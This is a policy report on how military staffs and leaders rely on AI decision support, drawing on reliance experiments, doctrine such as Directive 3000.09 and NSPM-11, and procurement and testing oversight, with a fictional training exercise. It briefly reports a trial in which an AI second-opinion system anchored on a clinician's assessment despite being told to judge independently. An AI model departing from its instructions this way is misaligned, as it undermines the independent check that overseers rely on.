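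Explanations can also increase people's confidence without improving their answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw its explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy, but the explanation only raised their confidence.

Explanations that point to evidence have better results. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people relied on wrong fact-checking advice no more when given explanations built on extracts from the evidence than when given no explanation. The paper also warned that a system could mislead people by selecting evidence that favored its answer. A useful display of a reported troop movement would therefore show the original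 image, its date and any conflicting reports.

### Asking for the user's judgment first

If officers write down their own estimate before seeing the AI's, they have to examine the evidence, and any disagreement with the AI becomes visible. But an independent estimate doesn't stop the AI from influencing the final one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave a weight of 0.55 to their own initial estimate and 0.44 to the AI's when making their final estimate. An officer who did the same would move almost halfway toward the AI's estimate. That may be reasonable if the two are about equally reliable, but it is dangerous if the officer moves just as far when the AI is wrong.

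*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a stricter procedure, in which people judged whether two faces matched and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. They kept their correct answer 84 percent of the time when the advice was wrong, and corrected their mistake 59 percent of the time when it was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that with the other way of presenting advice, even though these figures suggest that people could tell good advice from bad. The procedure also has a weakness in a crisis, because officers who know the rule will interpret silence as agreement, even if the software has failed.

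People who are sure of their first answer may also ignore good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of initial confidence lowered the odds of accepting a conflicting recommendation by about 42 percent. That would help if confident people were usually right, but the security officials surveyed in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* were badly overconfident.

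The AI's answer must also be independent of the officer's. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI in medical diagnosis, found signs that an AI system giving a second opinion had anchored on the clinician's first assessment, even though it had been instructed to analyze the case independently first. A headquarters could avoid this by running the software before anyone enters an estimate, and hiding the result until the officers have written down their own estimates.

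### Presenting the strongest contrary reading

A staff could also require someone, or another AI system, to argue that the main assessment is wrong. If the software labels a mobilization as preparation for an attack, the challenger might argue that the neighbor is mobilizing because it fears being attacked. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is the closest test of this idea. People in the study received advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each of which was right 70 percent of the time and gave reasons. The panels of three sometimes agreed and sometimes split two to one.

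| Prediction | Switched to the majority's right answer: unanimous panel | Same: split panel | Kept own right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Same: split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Whether someone wants a second date | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenter made people much less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. Some of that caution was justified, because unanimous panels were right more often than split ones. But the figures don't show that dissent helped people recognize which side was right. When panels of five split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

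*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows that people may also ignore disagreement. Some participants saw the AI's overall answer along with two separate assessments, one based on a car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two assessments conflicted, seeing them had no detectable effect on people's decisions. When they agreed, people followed the AI more, although its overall answer was no more likely to be right. Across all cases, showing the separate assessments lowered the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 42 to 36 percent.

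Neither experiment tested deliberately building the best opposing case. A language model can write a plausible argument for almost any position, so attaching a contrary reading to every assessment could make strong and weak warnings look equally doubtful. The contrary reading would be more useful if it had to name evidence that would differ between the two explanations. For instance, if the neighbor is preparing to attack, its engineers should be clearing lanes through its own minefields, and staff can request new images to check.

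### Adding a second system

A second system helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's. If three advisers are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. With five such advisers, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time, but the chance that they don't all agree rises from 48 to 67 percent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement can be normal even among ideal advisers. A commander who treats every disagreement as a malfunction would lose the benefit of consulting several advisers.

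Language models are far from independent, however. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates how many independent forecasters a group is worth. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents built on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2 percent).

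Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. That probably exaggerates the problem, because forecasters who hedge all give probabilities that are too low for events that happen and too high for events that don't, so their errors are correlated even if they share no particular misconception.

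Multiple-choice tests avoid that difficulty and still show that models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

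For a crisis staff, a second language model is therefore a weak check on the first, even if another company made it. An analyst who has not seen the first model's assessment is likely to be a better check.

### What training can teach

General education about AI has the weakest support of the three main kinds of training. In one study in the medical review, education did not change people's trust in AI. In others, knowing more about AI had no effect on people's decisions or made them worse. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* reports a more favorable result, but the study compared cadets with civilians and did not test a course. Education may still be useful for explaining base rates or how a particular system works, but an officer can understand neural networks without knowing when a given system fails.

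Practice with deliberate failures gives people direct experience of errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows the need for such practice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. Expertise in the task reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

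*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes that clinicians practice with intentionally wrong recommendations, though it did not test the idea. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier experiment in which people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they had stopped using it. If officers practice with wrong recommendations, instructors should therefore tell them afterward which advice was wrong and why.

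Learning from feedback has the most direct evidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people each judge 50 times whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence. The AI was right half the time, and people found out immediately whether each judgment was correct. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55 percent in the first ten trials to 87 percent in the last ten. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62 to 19 percent, but by the end they were accepting 92 percent of right ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart rather than just to trust the AI less.

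The task was much easier than judging an adversary's intentions, however. An ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones 97 percent of the time. When Li and Steyvers reversed the pattern, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44 percent of participants failed to learn it.

### When feedback comes late

In a crisis, feedback may arrive only after many decisions, when it is hard to tell which advice caused the result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defense, and another how many for attack. Players made up to seven decisions per game, with 30 seconds for each, and saw their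 final score at the end.

The timing of defense affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defensive aircraft late and gradually, but the defense adviser recommended a less effective pattern. After a bad game, many players kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attacks, which were the attack adviser's area, even though attack timing had less effect on the score.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. The players' actions fit that interpretation, but the paper includes no analysis of the questionnaires that asked how much they trusted each adviser. The study had only 26 players and no group that received immediate feedback, so it can't show how much of the mistake the delay caused. Parakh and Feigh also identified the best strategy from players' scores, without proving that it was optimal.

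The result still suggests a risk for headquarters that use several AI tools. If an operation goes badly, staff might stop trusting the planning tool even though the error was a false location from the intelligence tool. Asking each tool for a forecast that staff can check separately, such as whether a unit will move by noon, would make that mistake less likely.

### Does one staged failure teach discernment?

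One staged failure probably makes people distrust an AI in general more than it helps them judge when to trust it, at least when the AI is overconfident. In the simulated nuclear crisis described earlier, one bad failure made people less likely to follow a later false warning, but the experiment couldn't show whether they would also have ignored a true one.

Li and Steyvers offer a way to separate the two effects. Their model of how people interpret an AI's stated confidence is

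log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the chance that the person thinks it is right, b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in c. General distrust lowers b, so the person doubts every answer more. Discernment requires a larger w, so that the person doubts some answers much more than others.

With the overconfident AI, people adjusted their baseline trust quickly after an error (a learning rate of 0.46) but barely adjusted their sensitivity to its confidence (0.05). After a correct answer, the rates were 0.29 for baseline trust and 0.55 for sensitivity, so people learned to use the confidence figures mainly from the AI's successes. The pattern was different with an underconfident AI, but this result is still a good reason to include both successes and failures in training.

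There is little evidence that the effect lasts. Li and Steyvers ran one session of about nine minutes and did not retest people later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with an AI helped people reject false claims at the time but built no lasting skill at judging new ones. Even lasting skills could become outdated when a vendor updates the software and its errors change.

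### A one-hour exercise for a crisis staff

The following exercise, designed for ten officers, has not been tested. Each round is a separate fictional crisis, and the question is always whether a neighbor's troops will cross the border within 48 hours. The AI is right in six of the eight rounds, gives one false alarm and misses one attack. It states 75 percent confidence every time, which matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help the officers tell which forecasts are wrong.

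| Round | Evidence in the file | AI's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridging equipment and field hospitals move forward | Attack | Attack |
| 2 | Troops without live ammunition begin an exercise announced months ago | No attack | No attack |
| 3 | Two reports of missile units on the move, both from one satellite image that is a year old | Attack | No attack |
| 4 | The army cancels leave, evacuates border villages and issues ammunition | Attack | Attack |
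| 5 | Reservists go home and border crossings reopen | No attack | No attack |
| 6 | Radio traffic is normal, but an embassy reports engineers clearing lanes through their own minefields | No attack | Attack |
| 7 | Aircraft disperse and assault troops board landing craft with live ammunition | Attack | Attack |
| 8 | Tanks move by rail toward a repair depot away from the border | No attack | No attack |

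Each round takes six minutes:

1. Officers read the file alone and write down their forecast, its probability and whether they would raise readiness.
2. They see the AI's forecast and the reports it cites.
3. They write down the best reason to think the AI is wrong, and check it against the file.
4. They record a final forecast, probability and readiness decision.
5. The instructor reveals the outcome and identifies the evidence that should have settled the question.

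That leaves 12 minutes for discussion. Half the officers should do the rounds in reverse order, so one group sees the false alarm first and the other the missed attack. The instructor should also explain that attacks occur in half of these rounds but are far rarer in reality.

For each round, the instructor records the first and final answers, both probabilities, the readiness decisions, the time taken and which reports each officer opened. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends a similar record for clinicians, so evaluators can count harmful changes as well as helpful ones. The main score uses only the rounds where an officer's first answer differed from the AI's.

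Suppose the ten officers give 80 first answers. In the 60 cases where the AI is right, 20 of their first answers are wrong. In the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, 14 of their first answers are right. The table compares a first session with two possible results from a later session. It assumes that the number of correct first answers stays the same and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

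| Session | Wrong first answers corrected by right advice | Right first answers kept against wrong advice | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 15 of 20 | 7 of 14 | 62 of 80 |
| Later session: better discernment | 15 of 20 | 11 of 14 | 66 of 80 |
| Later session: general distrust | 8 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 60 of 80 |

The distrustful officers resist wrong advice best but make the fewest correct decisions. An instructor who counted only how often they caught the AI's errors would call their training a success. Instructors also need to score false alarms and missed attacks separately, because officers might learn to doubt warnings while still accepting every reassurance.

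With only 14 cases in one column, a rise from 7 to 11 could easily be chance, so an armed force would need to combine results from several staffs. It should test the same officers again about three months later with new files, different kinds of AI error and no feedback until the end. A comparison group that had practiced only with correct advice would help show whether exposure to the failures caused any improvement.

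## What should doctrine require before commanders rely on AI?

Before commanders rely on AI in a decision that could start a war, their staff should have to tell them which judgments came from software, how well that software has done on the same task, and what separate evidence supports those judgments. This requirement belongs in doctrine, an armed force's official guidance on how to plan and fight. The main public rules in late 2026 require less. They keep a person responsible for the use of force, and several require testing or training, but none sets a standard for how much reliance on AI advice is justified.

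### The rules in force

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and requires both to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also covers software that finds or ranks possible targets if the software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover a program that warns a cabinet of an attack, and it probably does not cover a separate advisory platform such as Maven.

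Even for weapons, the directive gives no figure for reliability. It requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, and the Pentagon's research chief oversees efforts to set minimum reliability thresholds. The phrase "appropriate levels" has also lacked a clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers have filled these gaps.

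The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline was September 3, but no new version appears to be public. Senator Gallego (2026) had questioned whether 90 days left enough time for analysis and asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including when it results from targeting recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would still exclude systems that only forecast attacks or draft options.

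NSPM-11 covers decision support because it applies to AI throughout the national security agencies. It requires AI to be reliable, and defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". That definition suits a radio better than a forecasting tool, since events that a perfectly calibrated tool rates 70 percent likely still don't happen 30 percent of the time. Someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable for each task.

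| Rule | Whom it applies to | What it asks for | Does it cover AI advice to leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The Pentagon and American forces | Human judgment, testing, training and clear displays | Only as part of a weapon system |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | American national security agencies | AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | Yes |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | States that endorse it, without legal force | Training, testing and well-defined uses | Yes |
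| British defense AI policy (2022) and the JSP 936 directive (2024) | The Ministry of Defence and British forces | Human responsibility, and users who understand the system and its outputs | Yes |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | NATO and its members, as a political commitment | Accountability, traceability and reliability within defined uses | Yes |
| American defense act for 2025 | The U.S. government, as a statement of policy | Human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders | Not directly |
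| U.S.-China statement (2024) | The two governments, without legal force | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |

The Political Declaration comes closest to addressing overtrust. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) cites the clause as a sign that governments now recognize the problem. But a state could satisfy the clause with a one-hour slide presentation, and in experiments, general education about AI has done little to improve people's decisions. NSPM-11 also ordered a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations, due in early October.

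The nuclear rules are narrower than they may sound. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would not violate the U.S.-China statement, since a human would have made the decision. Biden-era guidance was broader, keeping a person in the loop for actions critical to "informing" a president's nuclear decisions as well as those that carry them out. NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security along with its "associated guidance", which seems to include that rule. It also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex, so an equivalent may exist out of public view.

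Congress may add a firmer ban. According to Liang, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense act, approved in June, would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft doesn't prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

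### Why "a human decides" doesn't settle it

A human decision protects against bad advice only if the person has the time, information and authority to disagree. For example, three officers might have to approve AI-generated options before a general sees them. If the software produces 60 options an hour and each officer needs 12 minutes to check one properly, together they can check 15 an hour. They must delay the other 45 or approve them without a proper check.

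Even with plenty of time, an officer who sees a forecast of attack without the underlying reports can reject it only on instinct. Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options that neglect "creative, human-centered solutions".

Doctrine can give staff information about an AI system more easily than it can give them the authority to challenge its conclusions. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for operators to switch off a weapon's functions, but a junior analyst has no comparable way to reverse a conclusion that a general has already adopted. For similar reasons, Balis and O'Neill argue that "meaningful human control" is no longer adequate. They think commanders must understand AI well enough to challenge it, and that armed forces must also change their command structures and culture.

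The rate at which people accept wrong advice from automated systems is less certain than some critics suggest. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these were wrong. West Point cadets accepted wrong advice in only about 8 percent of the trials that included it. The rate varies too much with the task and the people for one figure to apply to all commanders.

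More human control can also increase risk. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the U.S. Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft. This is a good argument against requiring manual control everywhere, but it applies best where engineers have measured the machine's performance over many similar trials, and nobody has such a record for forecasts of war.

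Kahn still wants people to be responsible for what AI does, and Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but not sufficient. The law of war places duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and a court can't punish software. Responsibility also gives a commander a personal reason to question a recommendation. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Horowitz argues that military AI policy should keep humans accountable through the chain of command. He adds that this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances.

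Horowitz reads NSPM-11 as a step in that direction, but its sentence making commanders accountable refers only to obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It doesn't assign responsibility for a false forecast of attack. Doctrine could do so, but it would be unfair to blame an officer for approving a forecast that the officer had no chance to check.

### What a briefing should tell the leader

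Staff should label a judgment as AI-derived if they would have reached a different conclusion without the AI. Under a looser rule, almost every document from a headquarters that uses chatbots widely would carry a label, and readers would soon ignore the labels. In a border crisis, staff should use the label to tell the leader that the attack forecast comes mainly from software with no test record against this adversary, and that analysts have checked the images but not the forecast.

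An "AI" label could lead a minister to dismiss a good warning, much as Israeli military personnel gave less weight to intelligence about strikes when it came from AI. Showing the system's track record alongside the label should reduce that risk, though nobody has tested this with ministers.

Briefings should also separate the probability of an event from confidence in the estimate. Intelligence Community Directive 203 already requires American intelligence analysts to explain their uncertainty, describe the quality of their sources and distinguish evidence from assumptions. They must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two.

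Two tools can give the same estimate but deserve different levels of confidence because one has been tested more. Suppose both put the chance of an attack at 70 percent. The first has made 400 scored forecasts at that level, of which 280 came true, and the second has made 10, of which 7 came true. If the cases were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 65 to 74 percent for the first tool and about 40 to 89 percent for the second. A leader who would act only above 60 percent can use the first estimate, but the second tool's true rate could plausibly be below that threshold.

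These intervals also assume that the current crisis resembles the past cases, which analysts have to judge for themselves because the statistics can't establish it. Explaining that judgment would take analysts extra time and give leaders more to read. If nobody has scored a language model's forecasts, analysts have no interval to report, and they should say so in the briefing.

### What staff should check before acting

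Doctrine should require stronger evidence for actions that are harder to reverse. Directive 3000.09 already applies a similar principle to weapons, which must be tested to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A single AI warning might be enough to recall staff from leave, while moving brigades would require an analyst's confirmation. A strike would require strong evidence that didn't come through the AI. The action threshold already accounts for the harm of a mistake, but reversible steps also let a commander learn more before taking the next one.

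Fixed categories are crude, though, and officers may misjudge what they can undo. A government that brings its aircraft home the next day can't cancel the mobilization that their departure prompted across the border. Staff should also ask how the adversary would see each step.

Before serious actions, doctrine should require at least one supporting source that does not share the AI's data. Staff would trace each report to its original sensor or person and count those origins, not the reports. This extends the American rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm a missile attack. The main drawback is missed warnings. If two independent sources each detect 80 percent of attacks, requiring both to agree would catch only 64 percent. But if each gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, both would do so at once only 0.01 percent of the time. The stricter rule makes sense before a strike, but much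 less so before a quiet increase in readiness.

Some questions, especially what a foreign leader intends, have no second source. Strictly requiring one would prevent any action. A better rule would restrict the commander to reversible steps and require the briefing to state that the estimate is unconfirmed.

Doctrine should also assign someone to argue against the AI's output. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose a version of this, which they call cognitive red-teaming, to make challenging a recommendation a habit. The experiments on dissenting advisers support this only weakly, because a dissenter made people reject correct advice as well as incorrect advice. The challenger should therefore read the evidence first and say what observation would settle the dispute. The leader should receive the objection in the challenger's own words. The role takes an experienced officer away from other work,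 and it can become a ritual if everyone knows the challenger must object.

Doctrine should name the conditions under which staff stop using a system. These might include the loss of an important data feed, a software update since the last test, signs of enemy deception, or contradictory answers to the same question. Staff should agree on these conditions in peacetime, because in a crisis they may find reasons to keep a tool they have come to depend on. NSPM-11 provides a basis for this by requiring AI to be controllable, which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and take corrective action.

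An adversary who learned the conditions for switching off a system could trigger them, perhaps by jamming a sensor, to deprive the staff of a useful tool. Staff also need to practice working without the system, because a fallback that nobody practices is unlikely to work in a crisis. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend keeping an "analogue fallback", and the Senate draft would have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential military skills.

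Written records would show whether any of these rules helped. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to write down their reasoning. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls for reports after each operation and independent boards to investigate AI failures. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures and near misses. Such records need a strict definition of an AI failure, since Mackiewicz's table of AI and automation errors includes the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which it attributes to wrong coordinates. Officers may also write less candidly if they expect investigators to read the record.

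### One crisis, from alert to order

The following fictional crisis applies these rules to a government that must decide whether to strike first.

| Hour | What the software reports | What the staff do | What the leader or commander decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bridging equipment has left a garrison near the border | An analyst checks the image and its date | Order more images |
| 3 | A 70 percent chance of attack within three days | They label the forecast and report that the tool has no record in crises | Recall staff from leave |
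| 7 | A second tool also forecasts an attack | They trace both forecasts to one satellite feed and count them as one source | Request intercepts and an embassy report |
| 10 | Five military plans, all of them strikes | The challenger argues that the neighbor fears an attack, and planners add options without force | Telephone the neighbor's government |
| 14 | Still 70 percent, although the satellite feed failed an hour ago | They set the tool aside because its data are out of date | Continue with the analysts' assessment |
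| 18 | No output | They report that an intercept and an embassy both describe troops laying mines in front of their own positions | Reject the strike and reinforce defenses away from the border |

Without the rules, the leader at hour 10 might have seen two systems predicting an attack and five ways to strike first. The mines suggest that the troops there expect to defend, but the neighbor could be staging a deception or planning to attack elsewhere, so the leader reinforces without striking. If the intercept had instead contained an order to cross the border, the leader would have had good reason to mobilize openly. To strike first, the leader would still have had to judge that waiting would be worse.

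The checks would have weakened the defense if the neighbor had attacked at hour 9, because the defenders would have had their staff back but no reinforcements. A government with little territory to lose might reasonably move its forces sooner and accept a greater risk of alarming its neighbor.

### Do checks forfeit the advantage of speed?

Some commanders value AI mainly because it lets them act before the enemy can react, as Admiral Cooper said of the war with Iran. Checks could take away that advantage. CSIS uses the war in Ukraine to argue for speed. A single small attack drone there can require three to six people, and Ukrainian forces use hundreds of thousands of drones a month. CSIS argues that human operators won't be able to process the data or match the pace of future fighting. It also warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from the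 autonomous systems it already uses.

American targeting doctrine may be moving toward letting AI start actions under human control. Under current rules, people start them. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) summarizes Western reporting on a doctrine revision that includes this possible shift. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the Russian government has an interest in the subject, so this secondhand account is weak evidence of what the doctrine contains.

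The opposing view is that people need time to verify the software's output, as critics argued at the September hearing that Oliverio covered, and that decisions about war usually allow that time. The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. A drone crew may have seconds before its target disappears, while a cabinet considering a first strike usually has hours or days. CSIS's evidence is about decisions like the drone crew's, and CSIS also calls for systematic evaluation of how autonomous systems fail.

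A simple calculation shows when a check is worth the delay. Let p be the probability of an attack, f the share of false warnings that the check would catch, L_false the loss from acting on a false warning, and D the extra loss from the delay if the attack is real. If the check never rejects a true warning, it is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × f × L_false > p × D

If a missed attack does 100 units of harm, a mistaken strike does 1,000 and a needless increase in readiness does 5, the value of checking a warning depends on the action being considered. With a 91 percent chance of attack and a check that catches half of false warnings, checking before a strike is worthwhile unless the delay would do more than about 49 units of harm. Checking before raising readiness is worthwhile only if the delay would do less than about a quarter of a unit. The commander should therefore raise readiness at once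 and check the evidence before any strike.

Staff can do much of the work before a crisis. They can trace which tools share data, agree on when to set each one aside, and rehearse the challenger's role. These steps add little delay when the warning comes.

Missile warning is the hardest case, because leaders may have only minutes to decide. Nuclear-armed states could give them more time by moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, as Kimball recommends. Kimball also recommends that these states discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. But states with vulnerable nuclear forces will be reluctant to wait, and an adversary can't easily verify a firebreak inside another country's command system.

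## How can procurement tie trust to tested performance?

Buyers can tie trust to tested performance by defining the tool's task in the contract, having someone other than the vendor test it on that task, and giving the results to the people who will use it. They make these choices long before a commander sees the software. A general who sees a forecast on an official screen will reasonably assume that somebody checked the tool, though few people in the room may know who did or how. In late 2026, the Pentagon is pressing its buyers to field AI quickly, and its independent testing office is smaller than it was in early 2025.

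### How buying decisions cause accidents

Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the way armed forces buy software helps cause their accidents. In the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future operators try it only near the end. By then, changing the design is slow and expensive. The operators may end up with a confusing display, hazards that only a user would have noticed, or faults that testers found too late to fix.

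The USS Vincennes had no display of altitude trends when its crew shot down the Iranian airliner. Ding traces this to the 1970s, when Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the company did not include one. Jaffe had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. He recalls that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the engineers in one meeting of a few hours. Similarly, nobody corrected a known fault in the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, or covered it in the operators' training. Operational tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for radar-seeking missiles.

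Older theories of such accidents focus on what happens after a system enters service. One holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another, and another holds that a well-trained organization can prevent them. Ding accepts that both explain something, but points out that training can't make up for a display the crew should never have received.

Ding's contrasting case is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, the U.S. Air Force's own software unit, had built the flight-planning tool in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that continuous updates may not suit nuclear command and control. The other three cases all involve accidents, so they can't show how much the waterfall method raises the risk.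 Showing that would require comparing them with systems that militaries bought the same way and used safely.

Slow procurement also has dangers. *Compiling Advantage*, by Lord and Patt, describes how planning, testing and delivering new F-35 fighter software can take years, which leaves pilots with tools designed for older threats. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz says buyers should ask "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" An imperfect warning tool may still make fewer errors than an exhausted watch officer. Horowitz also expects people to learn safer use through experience, and a force that buys late will have less experience.

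These positions overlap, since Ding also wants frequent updates and early use by operators. The two camps disagree about whether a force gains speed by testing earlier or by testing less.

### What the 2026 strategy rewards

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told the Pentagon's chief AI office to get vendors' newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with rules on contracting and hiring. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

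The strategy still calls for testing, with continuous experiments in the field and feedback from operators "within days not years", which is close to what Ding recommends. In 30 days, evaluators can run a model on thousands of archived cases, but they could probably observe only a few headquarters staffs using it, and live trials would reveal little about rare errors. By the 3/n rule, a warning tool that gave one verdict a day for 30 days without a false alarm could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 10 percent.

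The funding rules may matter more than the deadline. Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Usage measures reliance, so a tool that officers overtrust would score well on it. The mission-impact measure could correct for this if it included the harm from bad advice, but the memo leaves the AI office to design that measure.

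Program managers must buy AI with interfaces and documentation that let a third party connect to it without the main contractor's help. A government test team could use the same access to test the system independently.

### Who checks, and who hears the results

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in the Vietnam War. The office judges whether new systems work under realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Former officials valued its reports as a check on the armed services' claims about their own programs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

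In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, saying that redundant work was slowing delivery of the best systems (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The office's staff told auditors that they had taken on more programs, including some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach users with undocumented faults. Authorized civilian posts had risen to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173 in a year, which GAO attributes to several causes.

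Oversight is thinnest on a fast-track buying route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programs on this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests. These figures cover weapons programs in general, so they don't show how many AI advisory tools went untested.

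Fewer people can now read the test results. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) states that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has defended the cuts to DOT&E as a way to save money. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued its independent evaluations. Commanders with the right clearances may still get the findings, but allied officers and most legislators' staff would have a harder time checking a vendor's claims.

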